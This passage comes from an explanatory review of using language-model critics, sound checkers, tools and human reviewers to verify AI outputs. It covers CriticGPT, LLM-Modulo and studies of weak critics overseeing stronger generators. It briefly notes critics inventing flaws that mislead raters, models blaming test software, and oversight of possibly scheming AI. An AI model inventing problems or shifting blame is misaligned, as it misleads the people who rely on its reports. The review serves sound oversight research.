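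### Stronger generators make less visible errors

A critic can also miss an error that it would not have made itself. Zhou and colleagues tested every combination of 15 generators and 15 critics on questions from 12 benchmarks. To compare generators on equally hard questions, they measured the effect of generator strength using only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the critics accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. Their acceptance of right answers was high even for weak generators and rose only slightly with generator strength.

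One example problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which covers 26 of the 36 outcomes. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then counted the odd sums as well and concluded that the probability was 1. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, noticed the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its solution followed correctly from the 25 outcomes it counted, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it.

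Qwen2.5-72B could therefore solve the problem but didn't use that ability on the second answer. This failure has as much to do with premise 3 as with premise 4. The weak generator's error produced a contradiction in the text, while the strong generator's rationale was coherent.

Question difficulty, by contrast, mainly affects how many right answers critics accept. But two reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested separately also caught more errors on easier questions. Both still caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

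How much a stronger critic helps also depends on how hard the question is. On hard mathematics questions, balanced accuracy levelled off early as the critic's own solving ability increased. On questions that the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, it rose steadily. On easy questions it rose up to a point, but among the strongest solvers, critics with similar solving ability differed widely in balanced accuracy.

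These patterns mean that a weaker generator can approach a stronger one's accuracy when the same critic filters both models' answers. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma-2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered their answers, the difference was 2.5 points, a reduction of 75.5% (75.7% in Zhou and colleagues' abstract). This result comes from one narrow band of difficulty. Across whole subject areas, filtering reduced the difference by more than 30% for most pairs of models.

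Much of this narrowing would happen even if both generators' errors were equally easy to catch. Suppose two generators are right 70% and 80% of the time, and a critic is four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one from either generator. By the odds formula, filtering raises their accuracy to 90% and 94%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 4. The Gemma result therefore doesn't by itself show that the smaller model's errors were easier to catch.

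### A weak critic over a stronger generator

A critic can help a generator that is more accurate than the critic itself. Suppose the critic solves each question and accepts only answers that match its own. If it solves a question with probability s, and its wrong answers match the generator's wrong answers with probability q, it accepts right answers at rate s and wrong ones at rate (1 − s)q. It helps when s is greater than (1 − s)q. With q at 0.6, the critic needs to solve the question more than 37.5% of the time, regardless of the generator's accuracy. A critic that solves a question half the time accepts 50% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so if the generator is right 90% of the time, about 94% of the accepted answers would be right.

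That requirement applies to each question, though, and a strong generator makes most of its errors on hard ones. If the critic solves a hard question only 10% of the time, it accepts 10% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Filtering then makes the generator less accurate on the questions where it most needs help. So a critic's average benchmark score is a poor guide to whether it can supervise a stronger model. Its accuracy on questions the generator sometimes gets wrong is more informative.

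A critic that can find errors without re-solving avoids this limit. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports what looks like an extreme case, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. The paper concludes that a critic doesn't need to be able to produce correct answers. But an agreement rate has the same weakness as plain accuracy. If nearly all the verdicts should have been "wrong", a critic that always said "wrong" would score just as well.

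Even when a weak critic helps, it usually helps less as the generator improves. The table shows why for a critic that accepts 90% of right answers. The two false acceptance rates are those Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, and the generators' accuracies are invented.

| Generator's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
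| 60% | 32% | 81% | 21 |
| 90% | 32% | 96% | 6 |
| 90% | 83% | 91% | 1 |

The drop from 21 points to 6 reflects only the smaller number of errors. The critic in the second row still removes more than half of them, which may matter a lot if each error is serious. The drop from 6 to 1 occurs because the errors are harder to detect, and the critic in the third row barely changes the error rate. About 84% of the answers it rejects are right, so asking the generator to revise them would mostly put right answers at risk.

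A stronger critic doesn't necessarily restore the gain. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as critics of Qwen2.5-72B, and neither raised the generator's accuracy by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty. On language and science reasoning, the smaller critic rejected more of the wrong answers than GPT-4o did. Training the critic on how the generator responds to its feedback seems more promising, since both CTRL and CADDIE produced small critics that helped larger generators.

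A weak critic can also get help from a stronger one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its answers to a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the judge also saw an assessment of each answer by a second copy of the strong model. The second assessment helped with three of five pairs of models, cutting the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points without making it reject many more right ones. In one of those pairs, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

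The critic and the generator were the same model in these experiments, so they presumably shared many errors. The critic still helped because it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and could support its objections with evidence such as an input on which a program failed. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked answers less often once they had the critic's opinion, and tended to report its objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to tell which of these two differences matters more.

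## Critics with evidence from outside the text

A critic that would make the same mistakes as the generator can still catch them if it has evidence from outside the text. With a calculator, even a critic that can't add can find that 40 + 60 is not 110. But if the generator misreads "half as many again" as "half as many" and writes 40 + 20 = 60, the calculator will confirm the sum and the critic may miss the misreading. Other evidence includes search results, program output, an answer key and the generator's internal states.

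### GPT-4 against a sound checker

Stechly and colleagues' 2024 experiments with GPT-4 compared self-verification with a sound checker on 100 problems from each of four sets. Game of 24 requires combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The graph colouring problems used small graphs. Blocksworld asks for a list of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the moves.

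GPT-4 proposed a solution, and the critic either accepted it or sent feedback. GPT-4 then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its input, for up to 15 rounds. The critic was GPT-4 itself in one condition and a program in another. In a third condition, the program gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

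| Problem set | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names first error | Up to 15 fresh answers | Up to 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

GPT-4's own verdicts helped only in Blocksworld. The main problem elsewhere was that it rejected valid answers, kept revising, and ran out of rounds with something worse. These are its acceptance rates on larger sets of proposed solutions:

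| Problem set | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% |

For Blocksworld, the paper reports that 72% of verdicts were right, but its error counts imply 82%. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted a smaller share of valid colourings than of invalid ones, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that a colouring was wrong. Its critiques mentioned lines that weren't in the graph. In Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

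The researchers conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. The results on three of the four sets support this. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first faulty move raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh answers reached only 72%. Fresh answers take less compute per attempt, because the input doesn't grow with each round.

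More guesses help less than the single-answer results suggest. If every graph had been equally hard, with a 16% chance of success per attempt, 15 attempts would have solved 93% of them. The actual figure was 40%, so GPT-4 evidently had almost no chance on many of the graphs, and a sound checker can't help with those.

### What changed with newer models

Some of the same researchers soon repeated the tests with OpenAI's first reasoning models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that o1-mini solved 96% of the graph-colouring problems released with the GPT-4 study, and that the larger o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems. So they made harder problem sets and added a sound checker, usually allowing up to ten rounds.

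| Problem set | o1-preview alone | With checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 moves | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

The checker therefore still helped better generators, but on harder problems. Stronger generators also made better use of it. On the hard Blocksworld set, the weaker o1-mini rose only from 0.9% to 10% with the checker. For some tasks, a cheap generator with a checker was still better value. GPT-4o-mini with a checker solved 97% of a set of calendar problems for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70. Where an ordinary planning program applies, neither the generator nor the checker is needed. Fast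 Downward, one such program, solved every standard Blocksworld problem in about a tenth of a second each.

Those experiments tested o1 as a generator. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to self-verification with 2024 models that were not reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Having it judge its own plans raised this to 85.5%, or 89.3% with a majority vote over five verdicts. A sound checker in the same loop reached 91.5%, so self-verification achieved nearly all of the gain possible with perfect verdicts.

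The critic's instructions were to go through the plan one move at a time, look up what the move requires, check that those conditions hold, and write out the resulting arrangement. On a set of puzzles with up to seven blocks, these instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4% without the rules of the puzzle, 64.0% without the three-step procedure as well, and 57.5% with only a request for a general step-by-step check. In most of its remaining mistakes, the critic accepted a faulty plan.

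This is good evidence for premise 2 in tasks with a simple checking procedure that the critic can write out. It also weakens the view that models judge by retrieval alone, although accuracy after self-critique was much lower with disguised names, at 37.8%. Accuracy with a sound checker was about the same, so the remaining failures came from the generator. The method improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but it did not improve the smaller Gemma 2 27B on Blocksworld.

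Feedback can also help more than it helped GPT-4. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers tried to make models forget particular algorithms, then tested whether the models could rediscover them. Without a critic's feedback, the models' attempts got shorter from round to round, and some models gave up or blamed the test software. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's success rate rose from 20.5% to 30.1% with its own feedback, and to 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model.

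### The LLM-Modulo design

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) draw a general design from the results of their GPT-4 study. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they propose a loop in which a language model suggests plans and outside critics test them, each specialising in one aspect of the plan. The system adds the critics' objections to the model's next input and releases a plan only when it passes.

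If the critics are sound, any plan the system releases is correct. The language model determines whether the system finds a plan before the rounds run out.

In this design, the language model can also translate a plan into the formal notation that a checker reads, help a user fill in an incomplete request, and help an expert write the task description that a checker relies on, but it does not certify anything. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that many reports of self-correction leave out who certifies the answers. If a person who knows the solution keeps prompting a model until it produces that solution, the person has done the judging. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues.

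The design is easiest to defend for tasks like Blocksworld, where sound checkers exist and are still worth using. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four models failed most problems with plans of 2 to 30 actions, most often because they proposed actions whose conditions weren't met. It recommends having a program block such actions. Nobody can write a sound checker for an essay, and Kambhampati points out that the lack of one also makes a language model's mistakes as a critic harder to notice.

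### Checking answers with search and code

A tool can also supply evidence and leave the model to judge the answer. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), frozen models checked their own answers this way. For a factual question, the model wrote an answer, searched Google for evidence, read a short extract from the top result, wrote a critique and corrected the answer if necessary. It did this up to three times.

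The table gives ChatGPT's average score on three sets of factual questions, calculated from the paper's results. The score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer, up to a maximum of 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then answering | 62.1 |
| Searching while working out the answer | 61.6 |
| Self-critique without search | 64.4 |
| Self-critique with search | 69.8 |

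Most of the improvement came from the search results. But the same search tool didn't help on average when the model used it to work out an answer instead of checking one, perhaps because a proposed answer gives the model something specific to look up. On grade-school math problems, which the model solved by writing short programs, critiques raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2% with access to the programs' output and to 77.0% without it. Running a program shows whether it crashes or returns something absurd, but not whether it solves the given problem.

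*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists tool-based critique as one of three ways to build an agent that drafts, critiques and revises its output, alongside self-critique and critique by a separate model. However, evidence from a tool can make a model's verdicts less reliable. In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a model judged whether each of 32 Java programs satisfied a stated property, with access to the raw reports of JBMC, a program that searches Java code for ways to violate such properties. With the reports, the model averaged 22.0 correct verdicts and 7 wrong ones, compared with 12.7 and 1 without them. It left far fewer cases undecided, but the share of its verdicts that were right fell from 93% to 76%.

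JBMC sometimes reports a violation that doesn't occur when the program runs. In a trial on 111 programs, a fixed procedure reran each reported violation in Java and left the case undecided if the violation couldn't be reproduced. The procedure decided 89 cases and got all of them right. The model did not see the results of such reruns, so its errors don't show that it would have misused better evidence.

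### What a sound checker certifies

A checker's guarantee covers only the formal description of the task that it works on. For example, in the trial, JBMC reported 12 violations that did not occur in Java. All of them involved text strings or library code, which JBMC represents with simplified models.

The translation into formal terms can also go wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini convert o1's plans into the notation their checker reads. If GPT-4o-mini had silently corrected a faulty plan, the checker would have approved the corrected version. For Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues describe a check that an expression equals 24. That check alone would accept 12 + 12 for any puzzle, so another check must confirm that the expression uses the four given numbers.

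A checker for plans can't confirm that no plan exists. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 of them as impossible. It produced a full plan for another 54. A checker would reject those plans, but rejecting a plan doesn't prove that the problem is impossible.

Program tests often leave much of the request unchecked, so wrong programs can pass, as they did with the small test sets in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments. Rule-based comparisons with an answer key more often err by rejecting correct answers, and *TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language, format and notation are a common cause.

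### When a model writes the tests

Many tasks come without a checker, so developers increasingly have language models write the tests, answer keys and rubrics (lists of marking criteria). In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models are much better at applying a criterion to one answer than at listing everything that should count as acceptable.

The simplest task used lists of 15 English words and criteria such as "contains a double letter". A model either judged each word separately or listed all the words that met the criterion. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missing and wrong words.

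| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The weakness is therefore in producing the list in one pass, and reasoning largely removes it. Smaller Qwen models also scored at least 0.98 when they wrote the criterion as a short program that a computer then ran. Both remedies require a simple rule.

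Software tests seldom follow from such a rule. The researchers asked models to write tests from a short description of a program, then ran the tests on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong programs. Tests written by Qwen2.5-72B accepted 42% of the correct programs and 3% of the wrong ones. By the odds formula, passing these tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 12, which makes them look like an excellent critic.

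But the errors are concentrated in particular problems. Only 39% of the test suites accepted the reference solution, a program known to be correct. Those suites rejected 1.4% of the other correct programs, so nearly all the wrongful rejections must have come from the remaining suites. Generating more programs doesn't help when the tests for a problem are wrong, because every attempt must pass the same tests.

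The usual fault was a wrong test rather than a missing one. In a separate sample of 164 test suites by Qwen2.5-14B, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution, because the model had miscalculated what the program should return or had invented a requirement. Reasoning helped less reliably here than with the word lists. On 80 of the problems, reasoning raised the share of correct programs that Opus 4.8's tests accepted from 49% to 79%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 39% to 32%, a drop that could be due to chance.

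Chen and colleagues tried two repairs. Discarding every suite that rejects the reference solution cut false rejections to about 5% or less, but it left only 5 to 39% of the suites. Correcting the expected results by running the reference solution made many of the others usable. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and these still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The model had chosen good test inputs and only got the expected results wrong. Both repairs need a program that is known to be correct, which is often what the user is trying to get.

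Omissions are also hard to find by review. When the researchers planted errors in the word lists, models flagged lists with an extra word 30 percentage points more often than clean lists. For lists with a missing word, the difference was 9 points, which could be due to chance. A reviewer can question a word that is on the list, but has to work out the list again to notice that one is missing.

Other studies also find problems with checks written by models. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a planning model wrote specific checks for each step of a task. These generally accepted fewer wrong results than generic checks, but they rejected more correct ones on two sets of programming problems. *MathConstruct* (2025) reports that in initial trials, models failed to write correct checkers for problems that require constructing a mathematical object with given properties.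 Detailed feedback from checkers written by people raised o3-mini's accuracy from 60.5% to 66.9%.

### Reading the generator's internal states

The last kind of evidence is the generator's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. Activations might indicate that the model is guessing even when its words sound certain.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tested this on agents that call software tools. If a user says "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent books a flight for a date it made up, the booking may be plausible, but the user never asked for that date. The paper's critic, the Latent Critic, is an adapter (a small set of extra weights) attached to the frozen generator. It runs while the generator writes a tool call, then outputs a short label, such as "ungrounded: date", that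 identifies what the agent should ask the user about.

The researchers compared the critic with a text-only judge of about the same size, trained on the same data. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a critic gives a higher score to a call with an invented detail than to a call without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Generator and test | Latent Critic | Text-only judge |
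|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, similar tasks | 0.966 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.925 | 0.884 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, similar tasks | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.649 | 0.630 |

The Latent Critic caught 38.7% of Qwen's invented details and the judge caught 28.3%, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the other calls. The critic added less than 10 milliseconds per tool call in the researchers' main system and 58 milliseconds in a simpler one. A separate judge takes longer because it has to process the conversation again.

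The advantage was clear for Qwen but within the margin of error for Llama. It may also have less to do with hidden information than the name suggests. As the paper describes it, the adapter receives the same text as the generator and recomputes the generator's internal states with small changes, so the critic is close to a retrained copy of the generator, while the judge was a different model. Both could have found the invented date by reading the conversation, so the test doesn't establish that activations reveal errors that can't be found in the text. But it suggests that a critic built from the generator can work well if it is trained for the task, even though untrained self-verification gave weak results.

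When the system blocked a call and named the invented detail, the agent recovered in 37.0% of cases, compared with 23.9% when the system reported only that the call was blocked. Success on whole tasks rose from 16.4% without a critic to 22.1% with one. The critic did poorly when the generator's output broke down, for instance into endless repetition. It also requires access to the generator's weights.

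## Critiques written for human judges

A critic can also help a person judge an answer that they couldn't easily check alone. The critic points out possible flaws, and the person decides which are real and how good the answer is. The main reason to build such critics is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. If the raters keep missing some kind of flaw, training can make that flaw more common.

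### Confirming a flaw and finding one

This use of critics also assumes, beyond the five premises, that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in code, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes such a bug. ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. The critic wrote that a user could get round the check by choosing a suitable folder name. A reader who had missed the problem could confirm it by thinking of a folder called "/safedir2".

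People also have to reject the critic's mistaken objections. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors a model had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and found that the other three proofs were correct. The model had compared those three with a human proof that covered more than the problem asked, and had counted the extra case as missing from the AI-written ones. An expert can settle such an objection by rereading the problem.

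Other objections are matters of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming. Even experts may disagree about that. Splitting up a hard judgement helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and the paper treats this as an open question for safety research.

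Some evidence suggests that people do better when they judge critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 46% of the mathematics exam questions correctly, and people alone did worse. People who criticised the model's answers reached 53%, and people who criticised the model's critiques reached 56%. But each stage also gave people more material to work from, which may explain part of the gain.

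Even if people judge every objection correctly, they can still miss flaws that the critic doesn't mention. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof that GPT-6 Pro repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three more reviews by other AI tools found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In the founding study, Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fine-tuned language models to write critiques, using examples written by people. The models mainly critiqued summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

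People then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without critiques. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose.

Those counts could be inflated if people had accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and record what it was. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques, an increase of two-thirds, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 50%. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers', so the extra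 critiques were not much worse than the rest.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

A model might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by measuring three abilities on the same scale:

- Generating (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discriminating (D) is the average quality when the model writes N answers and keeps the one it rates least likely to contain a flaw.
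- Critiquing (C) is the average quality when the model writes N answers and a critique of each, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the least serious valid criticism wins.

Suppose half of a model's summaries are good and N is 2, as in the main results. Then a quarter of pairs contain two good summaries, a quarter contain two bad ones, and half contain one of each. If the model picks the good summary in 90% of the mixed pairs, D is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If its critiques lead a person to the good summary in 70% of the mixed pairs, C is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60.

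Song and colleagues later called the 20-point difference between D and G the generation-verification gap. The 10-point difference between D and C means the model's scores separate good summaries from bad ones better than its critiques do, so a person who relied on the critiques would accept some summaries that the model had scored as flawed.

In the experiments, D was higher than C for summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the difference between D and C stayed about the same. On artificial tasks, D was higher for 3-SAT, but C was higher for addition and reading-comprehension questions. C has one advantage in this comparison because someone checks each critique, so the model can raise an objection that is probably wrong and the checker will discard it if it is.

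A gap between D and C doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and failed to report it. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might instead recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer makes more mistakes. They had no objective standard for a good summary, and people agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing critiques. Checking a summary took people ten minutes at most, so the benefits might not carry over to harder tasks. Because the models learned by imitating people's critiques, they were unlikely to raise an objection that a person wouldn't have thought of.

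### Finding bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to criticise short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. For training examples, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what the bug was. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

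Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and, according to the paper's abstract, 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made itself. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), instead gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the critic.

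Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more trivial complaints and invented problems. The researchers adjusted this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised,

where a larger k favours longer critiques.

Some people started from the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more complete than the critic's own, but contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. They deleted comments more often than they added them.

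CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may be due to reviewers believing mistaken critiques, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing problems the model invented. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the critiques led to better-trained models.

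### Whether people judge more accurately

A critic can add comments to a review without helping the reviewer find more of the serious flaws. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review programs with planted defects, giving them a different kind of help for each program. When the developers started from a review by GPT-4, which on average covered 42% of the defects, they kept 89% of the issues it had raised. They found a median of 50% of the defects, the same as when they started without one. They reported more minor issues, mostly on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, and saved no time.

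For some programs, the developers instead started from a review that covered every planted defect and kept nearly all of it. This is only weak evidence that they could confirm real flaws, because they also kept most of the content of GPT-4's reviews. Even a perfect review saved them no time, since they still had to check each comment against the code.

Critics can save time on some tasks. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), a program marked possible errors before people evaluated the translations. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, though the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Evaluators also agreed more, partly because they all started from the same marks, so their agreement isn't good evidence of accuracy. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reported that lists of possible issues helped them find errors in proofs faster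 and more accurately, but that was their own impression.

People can also do worse with a model's help than they would by accepting its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and an invented language. An older OpenAI model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually right. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, up from about 55%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but not overall.

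The information a critic shows people also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences by Google's Gemini were accurate. A fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right about 69% of the time and the model about 60%. The study therefore relied on people for those sentences and tested nine ways of helping them.

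Only one kind of help significantly raised people's accuracy, to 73.3%. It showed them search results and quotations that the model had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When people saw the reasoning and verdict too, they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. The combined system was right on 91.3% of all the sentences when it used majority votes from people who had seen the evidence, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

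In a later round, people from the same pool were better at the task after practice, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than having no help.

Hearing both sides may also protect people from a misleading critic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. This is a harsh test of a single adviser, because the researchers had it defend the false statement as often as the true one. Accuracy after a debate was also not far above the 50% expected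 from guessing. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing people a case for each verdict didn't help.

### What has changed with newer models

Current critics can probably find more real flaws than critics did in the older experiments. The older findings about over-reliance are more likely to hold, since Jain and colleagues observed over-reliance even with a fact-checker that was more accurate than most people.

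Newer models still raise some mistaken objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. About 26% of the issues the models raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned. The study did not compare the models' critiques with their ability to rank papers, so it doesn't show whether the gap between discriminating and critiquing has closed.

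*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and overemphasise minor issues.

Tools and training can reduce false alarms without making a critic miss more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI uses in its own work. They say CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

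The researchers still accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that often bothers them for nothing. They want a comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost:

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm) > 0,

where P is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would cost an hour is then worth reporting if P is above 21%, but one that would cost 6 minutes is worth reporting only if P is above 94%.

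Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, or how often programmers act on a mistaken comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

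## Keeping the generator fixed compared with training it

The reward used to train a critic can usually train the generator instead. If a program can check the answers to training questions, a developer who has the generator's weights can train the generator directly on that reward. A frozen generator with a critic should therefore be compared with a trained generator, as well as with the frozen generator alone.

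### Two uses of the same reward

Polezhaev and colleagues made this comparison on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They trained their 4-billion-parameter agent on the task until its success rate stopped rising, then froze it and trained a new critic with it. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Critic | Supplied passages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
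| Original | None | 21.56 | 10.38 |
| Original | Trained with the original agent | 46.88 | 21.13 |
| Trained | None | 49.69 | 19.69 |
| Trained | Trained with the original agent | 51.69 | 24.44 |
| Trained | Trained with the trained agent | 63.56 | 23.38 |

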